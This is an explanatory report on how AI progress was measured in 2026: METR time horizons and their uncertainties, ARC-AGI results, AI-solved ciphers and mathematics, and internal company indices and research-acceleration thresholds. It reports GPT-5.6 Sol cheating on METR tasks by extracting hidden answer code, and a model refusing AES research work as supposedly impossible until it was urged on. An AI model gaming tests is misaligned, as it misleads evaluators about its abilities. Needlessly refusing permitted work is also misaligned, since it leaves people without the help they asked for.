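The table gives the revised estimates for five models. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra wrote it in March, two days after METR corrected an error that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter.

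| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

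The pace depends on the starting date and the tasks. METR calculated these doubling times, and the last column converts them to growth per year.

| Period | Set of tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
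| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17 times |

On either set of tasks, growth is faster over the more recent period, which agrees with Epoch AI's finding that growth in this measure sped up when reasoning models arrived. But switching to the new tasks also shortened the doubling time for the same models. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

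METR published another update in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, which would mean that task length grows about tenfold in a year. At that pace, a 12-hour horizon would reach 40 hours in just over six months.

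These doubling times of seven, four and 3.6 months each cover a different period or set of tasks, so quoting them in sequence, as people often do, misleadingly suggests steady acceleration. The latest figure, about 110 days, is almost the same as the one METR got from its original tasks for the period since 2024, and longer than the 89 days from the revised tasks. The evidence that growth is faster than it was before 2023 is much stronger than the evidence that it sped up again during 2026.

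Still, the growth has surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March, the forecast already seemed much too low to Cotra. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

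### The unit problem again

Each doubling of the length of task a model can complete may not represent the same improvement in the model. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 26 models. They used a form of item response theory to estimate how difficult each task was for the models, then compared this with how long the task took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose.

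Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the flat stretch in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was beyond it by early 2025, so some of the rapid growth between them may reflect the tasks more than the models. This cannot explain growth from one hour to twelve, where the relationship is close to a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

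### How uncertain the estimates are

The selection of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. In March 2026, METR found that another equally reasonable selection could often double or halve a model's horizon. The uncertainty is greatest for the strongest models, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. None of the 228 tasks was longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting at least eight hours, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

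A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks were public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Nearly all of the difference for Opus 4.6 came from a few machine-learning research tasks, including one on which it succeeded every time and Opus 4.5 had failed every time. Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this type of task, which involves making a program perform as well as possible. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the fall is just noise from using so few tasks.

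The shape of the curve also means that a model's failures on one-minute tasks can raise its estimated ability on day-long ones. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Occasional failures on very easy tasks force the fitted curve to be shallow, and a shallow curve takes longer to drop to 50%. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours.

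The times recorded for humans are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated, which tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

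Ignoring failed attempts causes an error in the other direction. Suppose two engineers finish a task in three hours and two others give up after six. METR would record a length of three hours, although a typical engineer would need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

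| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Using another reasonable curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Leaving out public tasks | Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, most others change by 10% or less |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | The best models fall by perhaps 30%, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |
| Treating every task over 8 hours as 8 hours long | Recent models fall by 10% to 15% |
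| Counting failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |

These effects partly overlap, so adding them up would not give a corrected figure. The first four come from METR, which notes that the results mostly stay within its very wide confidence intervals.

The doubling time is much more certain than any single horizon. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. A systematic error in human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but it would change them all by the same proportion and leave the doubling time unchanged. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, the error would shift the date at which models reached a given horizon by about five months.

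An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. The recorded times would then be too short for the tasks that separate the newest models, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

Cheating is another problem, and better statistics cannot fix it. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Counting cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures may hide an ability to solve the task honestly.

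### What the November 2026 update added

By spring 2026, the tasks were almost too easy to measure what models could do. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, concluding that it would need more hard tasks.

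The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. With longer tasks, evaluators can distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon. Human times are still uncertain, though, because having several engineers spend a week or more on each task is slow and expensive, so evaluators who want many long tasks will usually have to estimate some of the times.

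The update also uses the METR Capability Index (MCI). A combined score like this generally does not need a human completion time for every task, so it can use a wider range of evidence than a time horizon, including tests whose difficulty has little to do with how long they take. This makes the MCI a useful second measure of the trend.

### Tasks that require judgement

Epoch AI warns that fast progress may be limited to verifiable tasks. This warning applies to the time horizon too, because a program can check the results of all METR's original tasks. A researcher also has to decide which question to study, which measurements matter and whether a surprising result is worth pursuing. The time horizon could keep doubling while models remain poor at these decisions.

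METR had seen signs of this before the update, in June, when Mythos 5 made poor choices on an open-ended research task about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 included Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. That month METR also tested Claude Opus 5.5 on two contrasting tasks, among others. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which training time and loss determine the result. The other used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated for quality.

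The November update included two judgement tasks related to automating AI research. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs.

Press accounts of the second task conflict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work requiring judgement. But Newsroom America also quotes METR as judging newer models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR judged models "clearly below the bar".

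METR's wording should take precedence, and it describes a clear improvement from a low starting point. The report that no design was useful could still be true, if a design can meet the bar without being one METR would use. Faisal's account is harder to reconcile with METR's wording, at least for this task.

The verdicts cannot show whether judgement is improving as fast as coding, because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is not a quantity that can be compared with a tenfold increase in time horizon. The verdicts also depend on the researchers' opinions, and small differences near the bar could change a verdict.

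METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, based on evidence available in September, shows the same contrast. METR considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its strong result on the restricted NanoGPT Speedrun and information from Anthropic. But it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

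## Finding patterns: puzzles, ciphers and new mathematics

To estimate a time horizon, METR has to know how long a task takes a person, but nobody can measure that for a cipher that no one has solved. Evaluators studying pattern discovery therefore either build puzzles around a rule that only the designer knows or look at real discoveries that models have made. Puzzles allow fair comparisons between models. Real discoveries are better evidence that the ability is useful, but measuring a rate of progress from them is much harder.

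### Puzzles with a hidden rule

The best-known puzzles of this kind are the ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet started in 2019 and the ARC Prize foundation now runs. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the foundation's annual competition, describes the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old solutions doesn't help. In this invented example, each starting grid has two shapes and a coloured cell in the corner.

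| Pair | Corner cell | Left-hand shape | Right-hand shape | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Red, 3 cells | Blue, 5 cells | The blue shape turns green |
| 2 | Yellow | Blue, 2 cells | Red, 6 cells | The red shape turns yellow |
| 3 | Orange | Blue, 7 cells | Red, 4 cells | The blue shape turns orange |

After the first pair, the rule might be to recolour the blue shape, the right-hand shape or the larger shape. The second pair rules out the blue shape and the third rules out the right-hand one, so the larger shape must take the colour of the corner cell. If the new grid has three shapes, the solver also has to guess that "larger" means "largest".

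OpenAI's o3 solved 3% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in May 2025. That December, Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, solved 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November 2026. Some of this rise may come from training on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the next test in the series, warns that even carefully built puzzle collections are vulnerable to this.

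ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and then reach it. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes six early games with eight to ten levels each. Every new level added mechanics, so a rule that was enough for one level may fail on the next.

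One game, labelled tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize describes how GPT-6 Astra played it with a harness that let the model write and run programs. The model began with a program for finding routes through the maze. It then added one for the rules of combat and another that predicted where the patrols would move. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened in the game, which is a way to find out if a supposed rule is wrong.

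The score depends on which levels a player completes and how many actions it needs. About 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles, played the games before the launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it.

### One test, two harnesses

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly in 2026. In the table, the standard harness is the one ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and the adapted harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The Decoder reported the scores for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Mowshowitz reported the November scores.

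| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Best models in March 2026 | Under 1% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward from one request to the next only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses long histories so that they still fit in the context window.

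This explains a pattern in GPT-6 Astra's results. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. The model could evidently find nearly all the rules, but with the standard harness it mainly struggled to keep track of what it had found. With the adapted harness and the highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

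An older model may also have had much of this ability. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its product, compared with 30.16% on the standard harness. The company benefits from a high score, and harness designers can tune their software on ARC Prize's public games. But if the figure is even roughly right, part of the later rise in scores came from better memory rather than better rule-finding.

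A change of harness cannot explain the whole rise, because scores with the standard harness went from under 1% to 79% in eight months. But a chart that mixed the two columns would greatly exaggerate the pace. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes the two kinds of result separately.

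ARC Prize points out that the games also differ from much of the real world in having fixed rules and definite goals.

### Old ciphers

Historical ciphers have no designer who can supply the answer. Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (June 2026) tested how well GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 could help with encrypted postcards. Most of the postcards used simple substitution, in which each symbol stands for one letter, and the AI solved selected typical examples. By October, people were using newer models on ciphers that experts had failed to solve for decades.

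The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story, describes a letter from 1809 that gave the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Carter Church, an AI engineer with very little knowledge of codebreaking, gave GPT-6 Astra an image of the letter and a single prompt, and six hours later the model had a solution. The pattern it found was the key, the letters or words that the symbols stood for. Church spent some evenings reviewing the result, then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it.

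Church told Live Science that a solution like this is "mechanically testable", because a wrong key has essentially no chance of producing coherent text that fits the history. Whether that is true depends on the length of the message. A simple substitution cipher with 26 letters has 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. The mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), put the redundancy of English at about 3.2 bits per letter. Each additional letter of cipher text therefore leaves only about one in nine of the wrong keys still producing plausible English (1/2^3.2 ≈ 0.11). The number of letters needed to rule out nearly all of them is:

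88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

With much less text than this, many different keys produce readable messages, so a convincing solution may be wrong. A solver who also has to guess the type of cipher needs more text.

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, passed on a report from the same period that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. Readers soon posted a link to a claimed refutation. The cipher is only two lines of numbers, and one reader found an unsourced statement on Wikipedia that it doesn't appear in the original 1653 book. It is too early to count this as a discovery, since specialists haven't settled the matter.

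The evidence is much better for a German army message of 10 July 1941, enciphered on an Enigma machine, which people had been trying to break since 2005. Frode Weierud, who publishes unbroken Enigma messages on the web, describes the solution in *The MVUEH Break*. Carter Leffer told GPT-6 Astra only to see whether it could break any of the messages on Weierud's site. The model picked this one and suspected that its text was related to that of another message from the same day, which Alex Shovkoplyas had broken in 2017. That message contained the place name Rosenow twice in a row, and the model used the repeated name as a crib, which is a guess at part of the text. It then wrote an Enigma simulator and a program to search for machine settings that would turn the crib into the letters actually sent.

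The settings it found produced nearly the same text as the message broken in 2017, except that the sender had misspelled "Bitte" as "Btte" and had not repeated the signature. An Enigma of this type has about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings, so by Shannon's calculation roughly 21 letters would be enough to identify the right one, and this message has 82. Weierud says it was immediately clear that the solution was correct.

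Weierud also writes that the model made the break "entirely on its own", which fairly describes the work in September. But the crib came from a message that a person had broken nine years earlier, and other people had transcribed and published both texts.

Human research was even more important in deciphering five messages that Walter Koehler, a German agent in the United States, sent in February 1944. According to Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026), the security researcher Eren Bozbulut found a similar message in US Coast Guard archives. Working with several AI models, Bozbulut compared the texts and worked out that the key came from passages in an 1893 Dutch prayer book. The same method then deciphered all five messages, which would be very unlikely if the method were wrong.

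Since mid-September 2026, AI has cracked most of the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list. This may partly reflect a sudden jump in ability, since GPT-6 Astra came out at the start of that month, but more people also began trying once the first solutions appeared. Church points out that historians often leave ciphers like the 1809 letter alone because they take a lot of work and other problems matter more. Some of the solved ciphers were therefore neglected rather than especially hard. Tomokiyo says some of the remaining ciphers may go unsolved for years because models have less related material to work with.

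### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

People who set a problem are sometimes wrong about the pattern behind it. Many digital signatures depend on elliptic curves, equations whose constants somebody has to choose. In 2000, the US standards body NIST published a set of curves along with the "seeds" that determined some of their constants. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to produce weak curves.

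Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes the most popular theory about the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves, which is that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, made them from a joke sentence such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the answer in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, and people tried to guess the sentence.

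In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the sentence theory, writes Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The model found the answer in under half an hour. There was no sentence. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains the procedure:

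1. A program reads the computer's clock, as a number of seconds, and uses it to start an ordinary random number generator called drand48.
2. The generator produces one byte at a time, and the program treats each block of 20 bytes as a candidate seed.
3. The program tests whether the candidate gives a valid curve. If it doesn't, the program moves on to the next 20 bytes.

For the widely used curve P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate. Valsorda wrote a separate program that follows the same steps, and it produced the published seeds.

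The procedure reproduces ten seeds, which cannot be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and the procedure never needed more than about 7,000 candidates from one starting time, so there are roughly 4 × 10¹¹ candidates in all. A seed has 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible values. The chance that even one unrelated seed would be among the candidates is therefore about 3 in 10³⁷.

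The procedure accepts about twice as many seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda could not find out why the others were left out. Even if the NSA had picked the starting times and could choose among the accepted seeds, it would have had about 2³⁰ options, which Valsorda considers far too few to have planted a hidden weakness.

### New mathematics

Checking a mathematical result can take a few minutes or the combined effort of many experts, as two results from 2026 show.

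In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but squashing the square into a rhombus whose short diagonal is also one unit gives five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows barely faster than n. More precisely, for every ε above zero, the maximum stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

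An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. A disproof has to show that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arrangements of n points, for ever larger n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. Trying small arrangements would not reveal such a pattern. If δ were 0.01, for example, the extra factor n^0.01 would be only 1.15 for a million points and would not reach 10 until there were 10¹⁰⁰ points. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

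The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns polynomial maps. These are rules that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. One such map is:

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

Its Jacobian determinant, a number calculated from the map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. Here it is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 everywhere. The map is also easy to reverse, because the output (u, v) always comes from the input (u − v², v). Keller conjectured that whenever a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it.

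By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check a counterexample, a mathematician calculates the map's Jacobian determinant, confirms that it is a nonzero constant, and then checks that two different points give the same output. The map then has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that output back to both points. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

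That combination makes the counterexample good evidence of pattern discovery. There are far too many possible polynomials to try one by one, so the search must have used some structure in the problem. On tests like FrontierMath, by contrast, the examiner already has the answers.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A single famous result shows that a model can make a discovery, but not how often it does. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gives a better idea of how often, because we know roughly how many problems its model tried. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

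The model therefore made some progress on about 9% of the problems. There are nearly two manuscripts for each problem, so counting manuscripts instead would make the result look almost twice as large. "Solutions or progress" also includes partial steps as well as complete answers, so the share of problems fully solved may be well below 9%.

OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. That is 0.4% of the 722 papers, but it includes only papers with errors that someone noticed within a day.

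A count of solved problems can mislead without the number attempted. Suppose one model solves 40 of 400 open problems and its successor solves 200 of 4,000. The successor has made five times as many discoveries, but at half the success rate. It might still be the better model if its problems were harder. We can't tell which model is better from either the count or the rate unless both models attempted the same problems.

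### When a solution is not new

In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The mathematician Thomas Bloom's website had listed the problems as open. Bloom replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post, TechCrunch reported.

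The answers were correct, and finding them was useful. Matching papers to a problem takes some skill, because the relevant ones can be old, obscure or written in different terms. But the announcement had credited the model with producing proofs, which is a different ability from searching the literature.

This mistake is much less likely with the unit distance result, because specialists had worked on the conjecture for 80 years and would have noticed a published disproof. The risk is greater with a long list of minor problems, where one person's failure to find a solution may be the only evidence that none exists. A model can also reproduce an answer from its training data without citing a source, so the user may not realise that the answer is old.

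### Turning discoveries into a measure

To compare models by their discoveries, evaluators would need a list of problems fixed in advance. A few such lists already exist. In *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, prinz (2026) took a set of German radio messages from a published list of 50 unsolved ciphers. Valsorda's reward applied to five particular seeds. But people choose which problems to try and usually report only the successes. Evaluators would have to give every model every problem on the list, with the same number of attempts, and publish the failures.

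The evaluator would also have to record human help, which is hard to express as a number. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. According to The Decoder, the model at first refused to work on the problem on the grounds that further improvement was impossible. After a researcher urged it to look for "genuinely novel ideas", it worked for three days and generated several hundred million tokens, with only three more substantive prompts. The human help amounted to few words, but the model would have stopped at the start without it.

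Counting discoveries also leaves out the time and money each one took. The AES attack took three days, while the curve seeds took under half an hour. A model that solves ten problems for $1,000 is a different kind of advance from one that solves the same ten for $1 million. ARC Prize publishes costs along with its scores, and evaluators could do the same for open problems.

Someone, ideally a specialist who had no part in the work, would then have to search the literature for every claimed solution. This may be the slowest step, because although a computer can test a cipher key in a fraction of a second, no program can establish that nobody has published the solution before.

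### What a computer-checked proof settles

About 45% of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's November post. Such code is usually written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions and from what has already been proved, so it would reject a proof with a sign error that mattered. Experts then don't need to read a fully checked proof line by line to find out whether it is correct.

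They still have to read the statement. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. Someone who overlooks this when translating a problem may end up with a valid proof of an easier theorem.

The check also doesn't show how hard the problem was. Lean accepts a proof of a conjecture that experts had failed to prove for 80 years just as it accepts a proof of something nobody had tried. The length of the code doesn't show this either, since a routine calculation can take thousands of lines and a brilliant idea may take ten. Better evidence is how many capable people had tried the problem before and whether other models fail on it with the same budget.

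That last comparison could help show how fast pattern discovery is improving. OpenAI linked solving open problems to a loss of about 0.76 only in hindsight. A direct test would be to give older models the problems and ciphers that newer ones solved in 2026. The older models finished training before the solutions appeared, so they could not have memorised them. If Opus 5 solved most of Tomokiyo's ciphers with the same harness and budget as GPT-6 Astra, the ability had existed for some time and people had only just begun to use it.

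## Measurements and milestones inside AI companies

AI companies usually test and use their models for weeks or months before releasing them, and they never release some models. A company's own measurements can therefore show a change in the pace of progress before public benchmarks do, but outsiders seldom learn how the company made those measurements.

### Private tests and internal indices

Developers begin measuring a model while it is still in training. They test checkpoints and use the loss after pretraining to forecast how strong the finished model will be. The records Anthropic showed METR in 2026 included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts of a future model's results, according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

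Companies also write private benchmarks, which are less likely than public ones to leak into training data and can resemble their own staff's work. Tom's Hardware describes two of Anthropic's. In one, Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the hardest and least precisely specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In the other, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

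This does not make Mythos Preview 17 times as good at the task. Suppose a program takes 100 minutes, of which 98 are waste. A model that removes 67 minutes of waste makes the program three times as fast, and a model that removes all 98 makes it 50 times as fast. The second model removes only about 1.5 times as much waste as the first, and a later model can beat it only by finding a different approach.

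Private benchmarks saturate too. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to miss further gains. To track progress over a longer period, the company uses the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview, explains that the AECI applies Epoch's statistical method to a mixture of internal and external benchmarks. The two indexes use different scales, so their scores can't be compared with each other.

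*Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic gives an unreleased model an AECI score of 186.3, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. At that pace, the 6.9-point gap equals nearly three months of progress.

A cruder measure is how much code staff produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By the third quarter, according to Infobae's account of the company's October securities filing, the figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level, though nobody suggests that Anthropic's research sped up that much.

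Anthropic has also surveyed its staff. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it used the answers to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

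### Thresholds for AI research

Companies also set capability thresholds in advance, so they can decide how to respond before a finished model is waiting for release. Anthropic does this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. The three documents also cover dangers such as biological weapons, but only their thresholds for AI research concern the pace of progress.

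The table paraphrases the Anthropic policy that took effect in July 2026, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. The wording for Anthropic follows Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

| Company | Threshold for AI research | Numerical part | Part that rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research | Twofold | Which earlier rate to use, and whether AI is the cause |
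| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None | All of it |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Fivefold | What counts as superhuman, or as a generation |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has helped to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | None | All of it |
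| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Comparable cost | Whether the automation is complete |

If AI doubled a company's progress, the company would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. It would meet Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold if a doubling counts as "substantial". Anthropic's threshold is the easiest of the three to test, because it has a number and METR has tried to measure it.

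### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how fast any AI company is progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free tokens, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

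Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models and relied instead on Anthropic's scores. METR could place each model on a timeline by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees.

METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had therefore made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 but covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This is another example of the problem of units, and here a company's policy depends on the estimate.

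The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR's overall judgement also drew on interviews and on data it could not publish. Most of the team estimated that the pace had doubled, though they would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

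Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

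### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The first of the two conditions in Anthropic's threshold is that the rate of progress doubles. If the AECI now rises by 29 points a year and this is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15.3 points a year. Double that is 30.5. The central estimate therefore falls short of doubling by far less than the uncertainty in the measurement.

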